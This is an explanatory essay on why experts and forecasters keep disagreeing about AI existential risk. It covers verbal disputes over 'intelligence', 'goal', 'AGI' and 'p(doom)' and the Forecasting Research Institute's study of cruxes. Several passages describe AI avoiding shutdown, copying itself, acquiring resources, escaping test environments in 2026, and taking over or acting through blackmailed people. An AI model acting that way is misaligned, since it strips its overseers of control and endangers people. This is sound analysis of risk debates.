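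The Harvard audience was also far from typical. These people had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and half of them already put the risk at about 50 percent or more, while the median AI researcher who answered a similar question in 2023 said 5 percent. Soares was both the speaker and one of the investigators, and some people may have felt they ought to report being more worried afterwards. The second survey also came too soon to show whether the change lasted.

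Newcomers can also become less worried after reading an argument for AI risk. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes a set of informal polls in which about 570 Americans estimated the probability of catastrophe, read one short argument and then gave a second estimate. When the argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it, even though many of those who lowered it said they found the argument fairly compelling. In the main poll, which had no counterarguments, 20 percent raised their estimate and 15 percent lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percent.

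One of the eleven arguments in that poll was a dummy, the bare claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling. So a newcomer whose estimate changes after a talk or a reading may just be agreeing with whoever spoke last, or choosing a slightly different number the second time, rather than correcting a misunderstanding.

### Informed people who still disagree

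Each side suspects the other of misunderstanding. Field suspects the skeptics, but when Grace and colleagues asked 671 AI researchers in 2023 how much of people's concern about future risks from AI was due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55 percent said largely or almost entirely. Those researchers may have been thinking of the general public rather than of Russell or Hinton.

Both suspicions are partly true. One of Field's respondents said the top misconception was that AGI would become conscious and try to eliminate people, as in many films. Consciousness does not appear in any of the AI risk argument's five premises, so anyone who rejects the argument for that reason has misunderstood it, as has anyone who accepts it because of the films. Another respondent complained that people assume the warnings are only about today's language models. A few minutes of explanation could clear up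 mistakes like these.

But disagreement can remain after people have read a clear statement of the argument. Grace and colleagues gave researchers a summary of Russell's warning that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Fifty-four percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But the researchers did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Explaining the warning again would not change this, because they already agreed that the problem was real and difficult.

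If the simple objections recur because newcomers keep joining the debate, veterans should eventually drop them. Some have, such as the forum commenter who used to say "just pull the plug out". But Samuel kept his for two decades, and in 2024 LeCun was still relying on good AIs to stop bad ones, five years after he had argued the point with Russell. This may be partly because the audience changes, since many readers of a magazine interview have never heard the earlier debate. Soares, on the other side, also started from the beginning at Harvard.

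Turnover therefore explains well why the simplest objections never disappear, however many people give them up. Misunderstanding explains less, mainly the objections that confuse AI risk arguments with films or today's chatbots. Neither explains why Hanson and Yudkowsky still disagreed after arguing at book length, or why the skeptics and worried forecasters in FRI's project could summarise each other's arguments and remain far apart.

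## Disputes about words such as intelligence, goal, AGI and p(doom)

Well-informed people might keep disagreeing because they use the same words to mean different things. The podcast study traced only one in 25 root disagreements to definitions, but it could have missed some. A more direct check is to remove the disputed word and see what the two sides still disagree about.

### Banning the word

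A verbal dispute is a disagreement that would disappear if the parties used a key word in the same sense. The psychologist William James gave the standard example, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. People who agree about where the man and the squirrel were can still disagree about whether the man went round the squirrel. He did if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it.

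The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), describes a test that he calls the method of elimination:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the two people still disagree about, and that is part of what they were arguing about before.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly about something other than the word. If there isn't, it is probably verbal.

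Some disputes are only about a word, while others remain when the word is dropped. If two people argue about whether Pluto is a planet but agree about its size and orbit, they may have nothing left to argue about without the word "planet". Jurors who argue about whether a defendant is a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he held the knife.

The test's result depends on who is arguing, because the same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a real one between another. The test can also fail when a language has no other words for the subject. If "good" were the only moral word, people who banned it would still have moral disagreements but could no longer state them. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English.

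### Arguments that continue after people notice the difference

James thought he had settled his squirrel dispute by pointing out the two meanings. But people keep arguing about some words even after they notice that they mean different things by them. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, gave "art" and "democracy" as examples and used an imaginary championship to explain such disputes.

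In a game like skittles, but with no points or judges, one team bowls for speed, another for direction, and another for spin. Each team's supporters call their team "the champions" because they think it plays best. Telling them that some people use "champions" for the fastest team and others for the straightest wouldn't settle the dispute, because they disagree about which quality matters most.

Gallie called such concepts essentially contested. People must use the word to praise an achievement that has several parts, which they can rank differently. New circumstances can also change what counts as achieving it in ways nobody can predict. Each side must know that others use the word differently. Gallie added that all sides must be trying to live up to the same original example, to show that they aren't just confusing two different concepts.

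Other arguments about words have a more practical purpose. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) imagine two cooks who agree about how a chili tastes but disagree about whether to call it spicy. Their choice of word matters because nobody will add more spice to a chili they call spicy. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a disagreement about how people should use a word. Similarly, if a law applied only to "AGI", a company and a regulator who agreed about everything a system could do would still have good reason to argue over whether to call it AGI.

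Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that these negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Chalmers's test is useful whether or not Marques is right. If Oscar and Callie stop using the word "spicy", they can still argue about whether to add more chili powder. The company and the regulator can likewise still argue about which systems the law should cover.

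### The 1998 discussion of the singularity

In the 1980s the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge began speaking about a coming "singularity". Robin Hanson thought that conversations about it wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea critically. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) explains that he invited 34 people, including Good, Bostrom, Leitl and Yudkowsky, to comment specifically on Vinge's version. Thirteen of them did. Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

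In his replies, Vinge reduced his idea to two claims: that people may be able to create superhuman intelligence after a few more years of technical progress, and that progress after that would be harder to understand than any before it. He admitted that the word "singularity" implied something would become infinite, but he did not mean that. Bostrom had pointed out that people used the word for at least three separate things: extremely fast progress, superintelligence, and an unpredictable future. Bostrom thought that if the first two happened but the future turned out to be predictable, whether there had been a singularity would be a purely verbal question.

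Hanson (1998) complained in *Singularity*, five days into the open discussion, that many people expected a sudden upheaval, but hardly any two agreed on what it would be or had the same reasons for expecting it. He had tried to keep everyone to Vinge's concept, but they preferred to discuss their own.

Yudkowsky (1998) replied the same day in *Singularity*. He objected that Hanson was treating the singularity as a concept in Vinge's mind, when it was a real event that happens to a civilization. He thought Vinge had noticed the singularity rather than invented it, and that the subject was "Earth's Singularity". He also thought his own version was close enough to Vinge's to stand in for it, because most serious flaws in one would be flaws in the other.

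He was right that what happens on Earth doesn't depend on what Vinge had in mind. But Yudkowsky's version included positive feedback, in which each advance speeds up the next, and neither of Vinge's two claims includes it. A critic who disproved the feedback would have refuted Yudkowsky but not Vinge, and would have had to start again with the next person's version. Objections can recur this way even when everyone listens and is willing to change their mind.

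On 16 September Hanson gave up, writing that he had wrongly assumed Vinge's concept was specific enough to hold people's attention, when Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Lorrey (1998), in *Singularity*, quoted this concession within hours and then proposed yet another concept, in which the singularity is the horizon of what a person can foresee. That horizon moves away as people advance, so nobody ever reaches it.

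Lorrey seems to contradict Vinge, who expected the singularity fairly soon, but they use the word "singularity" for different claims. Lorrey claims that people can only ever see so far ahead, while Vinge claims that machines may soon surpass people. Both could be true, so the two claims don't conflict.

Without the word "singularity", Hanson and Yudkowsky still disagreed about whether AI would advance through a few big insights or many small ones that take years to accumulate. They were still arguing about this ten years later, when the term they used was "foom".

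### "Intelligence"

Some critics of P1 object that intelligence is not a single quantity. They argue that people have many separate skills, so it makes no sense to call a machine "far more intelligent" than a person.

If the word "intelligence" is banned, a defender of P1 can ask whether one system could outdo the best people at research, programming, strategy and persuasion. If a critic says yes, the two were disagreeing only about the word, because P1 works just as well as a claim about a list of skills. If the critic says no, perhaps because they think getting better at one skill does little for the others, the two disagree about how machines will develop.

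The disagreement about speed also remains when the word "intelligence" is not used. In the 1998 discussion, John Clark asked what would happen if AI needed a billion small insights but the rate of finding them rose astronomically. Hanson replied that progress would then be faster, other things being equal, but that the question was how much faster and whether other things were equal.

Vinge suggested one way that progress might stall, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Under this rule, the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. If making computers a thousand times faster added a certain amount of effectiveness, adding that amount again would take computers a million times faster than the originals. Vinge did not claim the rule was true, and he admitted he had not defined "effectiveness" in a measurable way. To test the rule,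 people would have to avoid that word too and count something like completed tasks.

The ban also leaves open whether superior skill brings control. Another commentator, Michael Nielsen, compared people's relationship to AI with bacteria's relationship to people. Vinge found the comparison especially interesting because people have never dominated bacteria. A critic can therefore accept that machines will outdo people at every skill on the list and still doubt P3 or P4.

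"Intelligence" comes closest of the four words to being essentially contested. It is a term of praise, the human mind is the original example, and people rank memory, learning and originality differently. It also meets Gallie's condition that a concept's meaning can change with new circumstances, since people have treated first chess, then language, then mathematics as the real mark of intelligence. When a machine masters one part of what people do, the other parts start to look more important. People may never agree on whether a machine is intelligent, but they don't need to settle that to judge whether it could outmanoeuvre them.

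### "Goal"

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when a room gets colder than that and off when it gets warmer. People who use "goal" for something a creature feels or wants will say the thermostat doesn't have one, while people who use the word for any pattern of behaviour that steers towards an outcome may say it does. They agree about everything the thermostat does and disagree only about what "goal" means.

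Much of the argument over whether machines want things is similar. When Samuel denied that a machine has a will and LeCun denied that AI has a survival instinct, they were ruling out something like a human drive. Russell's coffee robot has no such drive and presses the button because that gives it a higher score. Samuel and LeCun could both accept this description without changing their minds about wills or instincts.

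The ambiguity also affects surveys such as Field's, in which 37 percent of the experts agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives". Someone might agree because machines feel nothing, because any goals they have come from people and are not their "own", or because machines will not steer persistently towards anything. Only the third reason conflicts with P2. Nobody can tell from the answers how many of the 37 percent had that reason in mind, so the figure does not measure how many experts reject P2.

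To find out what remains of a dispute about "goals", we have to ban the word along with near-synonyms such as "want", "drive" and "will". We can then ask whether an AI agent would act to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finishing its task. LeCun expected designers to build in safeguards that would prevent this, while Russell expected them to overlook some of the ways it could happen. That disagreement is about behaviour, and researchers can test it on existing agents.

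A few people may believe that only a creature with feelings could keep working towards an outcome despite obstacles. For them the two meanings of "goal" go together, so their disagreement with Russell is about more than the word. AI agents that spend hours working around software errors are evidence against this belief, unless the agents have feelings. Whether they do matters a great deal for how people should treat AI but very little for whether it is dangerous.

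### "AGI"

In Field's survey, AGI had to be better at research than the best human scientists. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a very different definition. AGI had to be on sale and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists forecast when most of them would agree that such a system existed.

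A system that made better discoveries than any living scientist but cost a hundred times as much to run as a scientist would be AGI by Field's definition but not by the panel's. The reverse is true of a cheap system that beat nine in ten professionals in every field but lost to the best. The panel's organisers were also inconsistent, since a footnote in the same report describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

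When people disagree over a word such as AGI, Chalmers suggests banning the word and giving each side's definition its own label. Suppose that in December 2026 one person says AGI has nearly arrived and another says it is a long way off. The first means research-AGI and is thinking of problems like the Riemann hypothesis, while the second means office-AGI and has noticed that AI still needs supervision in most jobs. Once they use these labels, they may find that they agree.

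The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament avoided defining AGI in one question by asking forecasters whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that it existed. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range predictions, put the chance that he would do so by 2030 at 1 percent, and AI experts put it at 9 percent. The question is easy to settle because someone can ask Bostrom. But forecasters have to predict his standards as well as what machines will be able to do, so two who agree about the machines may still give different probabilities. Hanson had tried something similar in 1998 when he tied the singularity to Vinge's concept of it, which he found too loose to be much help.

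The tournament's forecasters also answered questions about other kinds of advanced AI, which Rose Hadshar and the institute compared. The median answers from superforecasters varied enormously with the wording:

| What would have to happen | Superforecasters' median forecast |
|---|---|
| One AI system passes four set tests, including a two-hour conversation with people trying to expose it as a machine | Even odds by 2060 |
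| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or transforms the world as profoundly | 13% by 2070 |
| World output in one year is more than 15% above its previous peak | 3.8% by 2070 |

The superforecasters thought it more likely that Bostrom would announce AGI by 2050 than that AI would replace human labour by 2070. These forecasts would be inconsistent if both questions were about the same thing. Part of the difference may come from how the surveys were run, since the labour forecast is from a follow-up survey that more people took and that offered no reward for accuracy. But ChatGPT came out during that survey, which would presumably have made people expect AI sooner.

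These figures show how little we learn from hearing that a person expects AGI "by 2050". They also show a disagreement that remains even when the word "AGI" is banned. A forecaster who expects machines to pass conversation tests decades before they transform the economy is claiming that new abilities spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree with that claim, but the AI Futures Project would not.

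Banning the word also makes some objections easier to answer. Forty-two percent of Field's experts agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. P1 through P4 require only AI that is capable enough to be dangerous, which might come well before or well after AGI. Someone who makes this objection should be able to say which abilities would worry them and how far away those are.

### "P(doom)"

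The "doom" in p(doom) can mean human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilization, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes. There is no standard method for estimating the probability of any of them. Yet people often compare their values of p(doom) as if they had all answered the same question. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists guesses from 0 percent for LeCun, through about 50 percent for Hinton and Christiano, to almost 100 percent for Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy.

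A p(doom) also needs a date and a condition. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 percent chance people will build superintelligence by 2100, a 20 percent chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe if they did, and a one in four chance that such a catastrophe would kill everyone. This person could honestly give a p(doom) of 20 percent (if superintelligence is built), 12 percent (existential catastrophe by 2100) or 3 percent (extinction by 2100). Three people with these beliefs could each give a different number and think they disagreed.

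The condition makes a large difference. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and AI experts put it at 3 percent, about eight times as high. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters more than quadrupled their figure when they assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Anyone who compared that higher figure with the experts' original one would think the two groups differed by a factor of two at most.

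Even when people agree on the outcome, the date and the condition, they may mean different things by "probability". Lohn explains this with the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and have to say how likely a star is.

- One side out of six definitely has a star, so the evidence in favour supports a confidence of 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
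- Two sides out of six definitely don't, so up to 4/6 of the sides could have one. He calls this Plausibility.
- One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so a reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3.

The three answers differ because half the die is unknown. Far more than half of what matters about future AI is unknown, so Lohn suggests replacing a single probability with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Dividing the first number by the sum of the first two gives the ordinary probability.

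He applies this to a study in which a group of skeptics put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a concerned group put it at 25 percent, 250 times as high. The skeptics' three numbers could be 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5, and the concerned group's could be 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998. Both groups would then have the same Belief that a catastrophe will happen. They would differ only in that the skeptics thought they had strong evidence against it, while the concerned group thought hardly anyone knew anything.

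People can also mean different things by the remainder of their estimate. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe. If they regard the remaining 85 and 80 percent as ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32 percent, because each adds some evidence for a catastrophe and neither has any against it. If they regard the remainder as certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.68), or about 4 percent. Governments that collect p(doom) figures without asking experts what the remainder means could be wrong by a factor of eight. Lohn recommends asking each expert separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. He admits that this would still be an attempt to quantify the unknowable, and that different rules for combining the answers give different results.

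More precise questions would probably shrink many of the gaps between people's p(doom) figures, but not the largest ones. LeCun and Yudkowsky, for example, would be far apart on almost any version of the question. Lohn does not think the two groups in the study really had the same Belief. The concerned group was swayed by the fact that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the skeptics were swayed by how slow sweeping changes tend to be. The skeptics could accept every definition the concerned group proposed and still expect change to be slow.

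## Cruxes, or the questions that would change minds

When two people agree on what their terms mean but still disagree about the danger, it makes sense to ask what would change each person's mind. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the conclusion, and a double crux is a question that is a crux for both people. Suppose a skeptic would start to worry if an AI evaded a serious attempt to shut it down, and a worried person would relax if years passed without this happening. Whether an AI will do this is a double crux for them, and they could stop arguing and wait for the answer.

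Many questions would change minds on only one side of the debate. In a 2023 project, the typical worried participant thought that a widely accepted theoretical solution to the alignment problem would cut the chance of catastrophe from 25 percent to 2 percent, while the typical skeptic thought it would make no difference.

The project came from the Forecasting Research Institute. In the institute's 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters were still far apart after four months of discussion (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025). Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues then brought 22 people together to look for questions that would change minds (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The journal *Risk Analysis* later published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). Its participants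 are the skeptics and the concerned group in Lohn's example, whose estimates differed by a factor of 250.

### What an answer is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues rank questions by how far each possible answer would change someone's mind, weighted by how likely that answer is. The typical skeptic's estimate of AI risk would rise thirteenfold if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second about ten times worse than the first. But the same skeptic put the chance of this at one in 400, and so expected to learn almost nothing from waiting to see.

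Call a person's present probability of catastrophe *u* and the chance they give some event *c*. Their probability would become *u₁* if the event happened and *u₀* if it didn't. Then:

Value of information = *c* × KL(*u₁*, *u*) + (1 − *c*) × KL(*u₀*, *u*)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

KL(*p*, *q*) = *p* × log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) × log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

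KL comes from a scoring rule that gives forecasters the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. If the right probability is *p*, KL is the improvement in score a forecaster can expect from using *p* instead of *q*. The researchers use base-10 logarithms. They chose a logarithmic measure because they think a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than a rise from 15 to 18 percent.

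To give the result a scale, they divide it by the most that any question could be worth to that person, which is the value of asking an infallible crystal ball whether the catastrophe will happen. In their example, Alice puts the catastrophe at 20 percent and gives a 35 percent chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. She would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28 percent if it did and lower it to 15.7 percent if it didn't. The question is worth 0.0045 to her, or about 2 percent of that maximum, which made it one of the better questions in the project.

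Finding out whether an answer would bring two people together takes another measure. The disagreement *D* between probabilities *a* and *b* is KL(*a*, *b*) + KL(*b*, *a*), and:

Value of discrimination = *D* now − (*c* × *D* if the event happens + (1 − *c*) × *D* if it doesn't)

Two people usually give the event different probabilities, so *c* here is a compromise: the researchers convert both probabilities to odds, take the geometric mean and convert the result back to a probability. A question should bring the two people closer on average if its value is positive and drive them apart if it is negative.

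### When both people learn something and the gap grows

Here is an invented example with a concerned person and a skeptic:

| | Concerned person | Skeptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | 40% | 10% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 20% | 0.12% | 19.88 |
| If the event happens | 26% | 0.75% | 25.25 |
| If it doesn't | 16% | 0.05% | 15.95 |

Each person's figures are consistent, because the two possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the present one: 0.4 × 26 + 0.6 × 16 = 20, and 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.12. On average, the answer to the question would give the concerned person 1.5 percent of the information they would get from knowing the final outcome for certain, and the skeptic almost 11 percent. If the event happened, the skeptic's estimate would rise sixfold, but the gap between the two estimates would grow by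 more than five percentage points, even though both people had seen the same evidence and raised their estimates.

Whether this widens the dispute depends on the scale. On the institute's logarithmic measure, the disagreement falls slightly whichever way the event turns out, from 0.46 to 0.42 or 0.41, because the skeptic's sixfold rise is weighted heavily. Percentage points are probably the better guide for a government, since the expected number of deaths rises in proportion to them.

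People whose forecasts are consistent can't expect future evidence to push them in a known direction. Halfway through the project, one skeptic realised that their own forecast was inconsistent in this way. They thought there was about a 50 percent chance that events over the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upwards. That meant it was already too low, so they raised it tenfold.

If the two people in the example gave the event the same chance, they should therefore expect the gap between them to be the same afterwards, on average, as it is now. An answer narrows the gap on average only if they give the event different chances. By the skeptic's odds, the average gap afterwards is 16.88 points, because the skeptic expects that the event won't happen and that the concerned person will become less worried. By the concerned person's odds, it is 19.67 points, barely smaller than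 today.

### Eight weeks of argument

The project ran through April and May 2023. The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at below 1 percent in the earlier tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10 percent.

Every participant forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered only extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. Billions of people living permanently under the control of machines would not count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65 to 55 percent after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive.

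The skeptics read background material on the case for concern and questioned specialists from organisations including Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

This work changed the participants' estimates only slightly. The skeptics' median went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the concerned group's from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously that spring. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

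Small changes in belief are not unusual when opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had done so whether they or their opponent had changed their beliefs. About 34 percent reported a change, 24 percent reported none, and roughly 41 percent said it was complicated.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well. The concerned participants described the skeptics' best arguments much as the skeptics had: many things would have to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, the case for concern rests on theory, and people have controlled dangerous technologies before. The skeptics, in turn, could explain instrumental convergence, the difficulty of alignment, and the pressure on companies to cut corners.

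A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned group's list omitted its first claim, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Some participants also felt that the other group had misunderstood them. There may be a deeper kind of understanding that eight weeks did not produce, but the participants were well past objections like "just pull the plug out".

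### The questions that mattered to each group

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, giving people about ten minutes each for 33 of them and an hour each for the other four. The table shows how much some of the best questions about the period to 2030 were worth to the median member of each group, as a share of a crystal ball:

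| Question | Concerned group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Will three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 2.43% | 0% |
| Will two major powers officially be at war for at least a year? | 2.04% | Almost 0% |
| Will there be a widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment? | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Will evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
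| Will superforecasters put extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Will superforecasters expect a technology that could cause extinction to exist by 2100? | 0% | 0.45% |

Most of the concerned group's best questions were about alignment, while the skeptics wanted to know whether anyone would build a sufficiently lethal technology and whether AI would visibly seek power. Research that settled one group's doubts would therefore often not change the other group's minds.

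Each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is simple deference and think it more likely that participants would take such a change as a sign that something surprising had happened. But the skeptics would not infer this if alignment researchers changed their minds, so learning whether the researchers had become less worried would tend to push the groups apart. In one pair, Riley put the risk at 30 percent and would lower it to 15 percent if the researchers became less worried and raise it to 33.8 percent if they didn't. Claire put it at 0.0000001 percent and would not move either way. Since Claire also thought the researchers very unlikely to change their minds, the calculation gives an average gap of about 33 percentage points afterwards.

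Learning the answers to several popular questions would not have changed the view of the median member of either group. These questions included whether the American economy would grow by 4 percent a year, whether AI would become a partisan issue, and whether the government would require tests before companies release AI.

Another question asked whether AI would be responsible for solving one of a set of famous mathematical problems by 2030. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that AI helped find in November 2026 appears to meet that condition. The median concerned participant had given this a 10 percent chance and the median skeptic 20 percent, so most of them would have been surprised. But knowing the answer was worth only 0.29 percent of a crystal ball to the concerned group and nothing to the skeptics. If anything, the concerned participants expected that such a result would leave them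 slightly less worried. Major progress in AI can leave this dispute unresolved because neither side expected it to change their views much.

### The best shared question, and where it stands

The question that came closest to a double crux was whether METR, a group that tests AI for dangerous capabilities, or a similar project will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, one of the two versions of this question would bring the pair closer together than any other question.

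Learning whether evaluators find the capabilities would not bring Blake and Yael very close. Blake, a skeptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 percent, and Yael, who was concerned, put it at 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators found the capabilities, Blake would go to 0.22 percent and Yael to 30.5 percent, and the gap would widen to about 30 points. If they didn't, Yael would drop to 19.4 percent and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. With a compromise estimate of 22 percent for the chance that evaluators find the capabilities, the average gap is about 21.5 points, some 5 percent narrower than before.

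So the question would change minds mainly by making the concerned group less worried if the answer is no. A yes would raise the median skeptic's estimate tenfold, to 1 percent, but that skeptic gave a yes only a 1 percent chance, compared with 25 percent for the median concerned participant. Some concerned participants thought a yes would be mildly reassuring, because it would mean the tests worked and might prompt governments to act.

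By late 2026, AI has some of these capabilities. The agents that escaped their test environments that year are evidence that AI can get around restrictions and use systems nobody meant it to use. These incidents don't settle the full question, because that requires an evaluator to conclude that AI can do all three things in realistic conditions, including resisting people who are trying to switch it off.

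A partial answer may not settle much. One skeptic, James, pointed out in 2023 that the three capabilities might exist in a "Yes, but only barely" form and that the question did not require them to hurt anybody. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary also found the criteria unequal, since one would require a team of human engineers if the model ran on specialised hardware. In 2030 the two sides could easily argue about whether the event had happened.

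### What they expected in the long run

Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, a claim many skeptics outside the project deny. The median skeptic put the probability at 90 percent and the median concerned participant at 88 percent. But the groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 skeptics saying never.

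Rosenberg and colleagues identify four disagreements behind these figures, which match P1 to P4 closely:

- How long will it take for AI to far surpass people in every relevant field (P1)? Skeptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed humans, as with self-driving cars, and slow progress in robotics. Concerned participants answered that AI could act through computer systems, or through people it had bribed or blackmailed.
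- How often will AI develop goals that could lead to human extinction (P2)? Blake remarked that people kill cockroaches in their homes but nobody tries to hunt down every last one. Xander, from the concerned group, thought an AI would want the resources people were using.
- How well will society respond (P3)? Blake thought people had a much stronger collective sense of self-preservation than the concerned group believed. Teshi, who was concerned, called the leading laboratories reckless.
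- Will it remain hard to kill everyone (P4)? This wasn't just a dispute about a few survivors in remote places. The median skeptic gave a 1 percent chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within five years at some point before 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 32 percent.

All four cruxes are about what will happen and what causes what, like most of the root disagreements in the podcast study. The list does not include P5, which several skeptics accepted. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity should prompt the same response from governments as a 25 percent chance.

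The organisers also asked about a wider set of harms that AI might cause over the next thousand years. These were extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in typical human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When one of these harms first occurs | Concerned group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

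The figures are medians for separate questions, so the columns don't add up exactly. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) picked out the bottom row as the surprising result, since it means that even some skeptics see a real chance of disaster, though they expect it much later.

The estimates converge only partly because the period is longer. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was more than 160 times the skeptics'. For the wider set of harms by the same date, the concerned group's median was less than five times the skeptics', although the gap in percentage points was larger. Much of the apparent agreement therefore comes from counting outcomes that people could survive.

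### Objections to the study

The sample was only twenty-two people, and the organisers picked them because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them can't be generalised to AI experts. Their selection matters less for finding out why such people disagree, because a random sample would have contained fewer clear opponents. The small sample does make the ranking of questions less reliable. When the researchers simulated other groups by resampling their participants, the concerned group's top few questions mostly kept their places, but much of the order further down the skeptics' list was due to chance.

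A more serious problem is that people may not know what would change their minds. When concerned participants had ten minutes to answer, their median response was that two escalating AI disasters would raise their estimate to 37 percent. The median fell to 17 percent, below the group's starting estimate, when they had an hour to answer a nearly identical question. Concerned participants also tended to say that new policies would not affect their estimates much, but several later became less worried because of political attention to AI.

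Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with staff who work on long-term risks, funded the project and suggested people for the concerned group. The outcome would have disappointed a funder who wanted skeptics converted, and the institute released its data and code so that others could check the calculations. The funder's influence on who took part is harder to rule out, and eleven concerned people from other circles might have cared about other questions.

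The forecasts are also old. Although they were published in 2025, participants made them within weeks of the release of GPT-4, so the medians are poor evidence of what well-informed people believe in late 2026. The finding that the two groups needed different evidence has probably held up better, though only a repeat of the exercise could confirm that.

### Do the real cruxes lie beyond 2030?

Perhaps the cruxes are real but their answers will not arrive until after 2030, so people repeat the same objections while they wait. This hopeful reading of the results fits both the weakness of the short-term questions and the much later date of the question that was most informative for the concerned group. That question asked whether, by 2070, world output in one year would be more than 15 percent above its previous peak, and it was worth almost 9 percent of a crystal ball to them.

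Contrary to the simplest version of this reading, the two sides disagree about more than timing. Even assuming that growth on that scale happens by 2070, the median concerned participant put the probability of the catastrophe at 26 percent and the median skeptic put it at 0.5 percent. Participants also disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk. Ten of the 22 thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, and four saw no difference. The other eight thought it would make one less likely, for instance because it would show that people had learned to control powerful AI. If the economy did grow that fast, each side could claim that events had proved it right.

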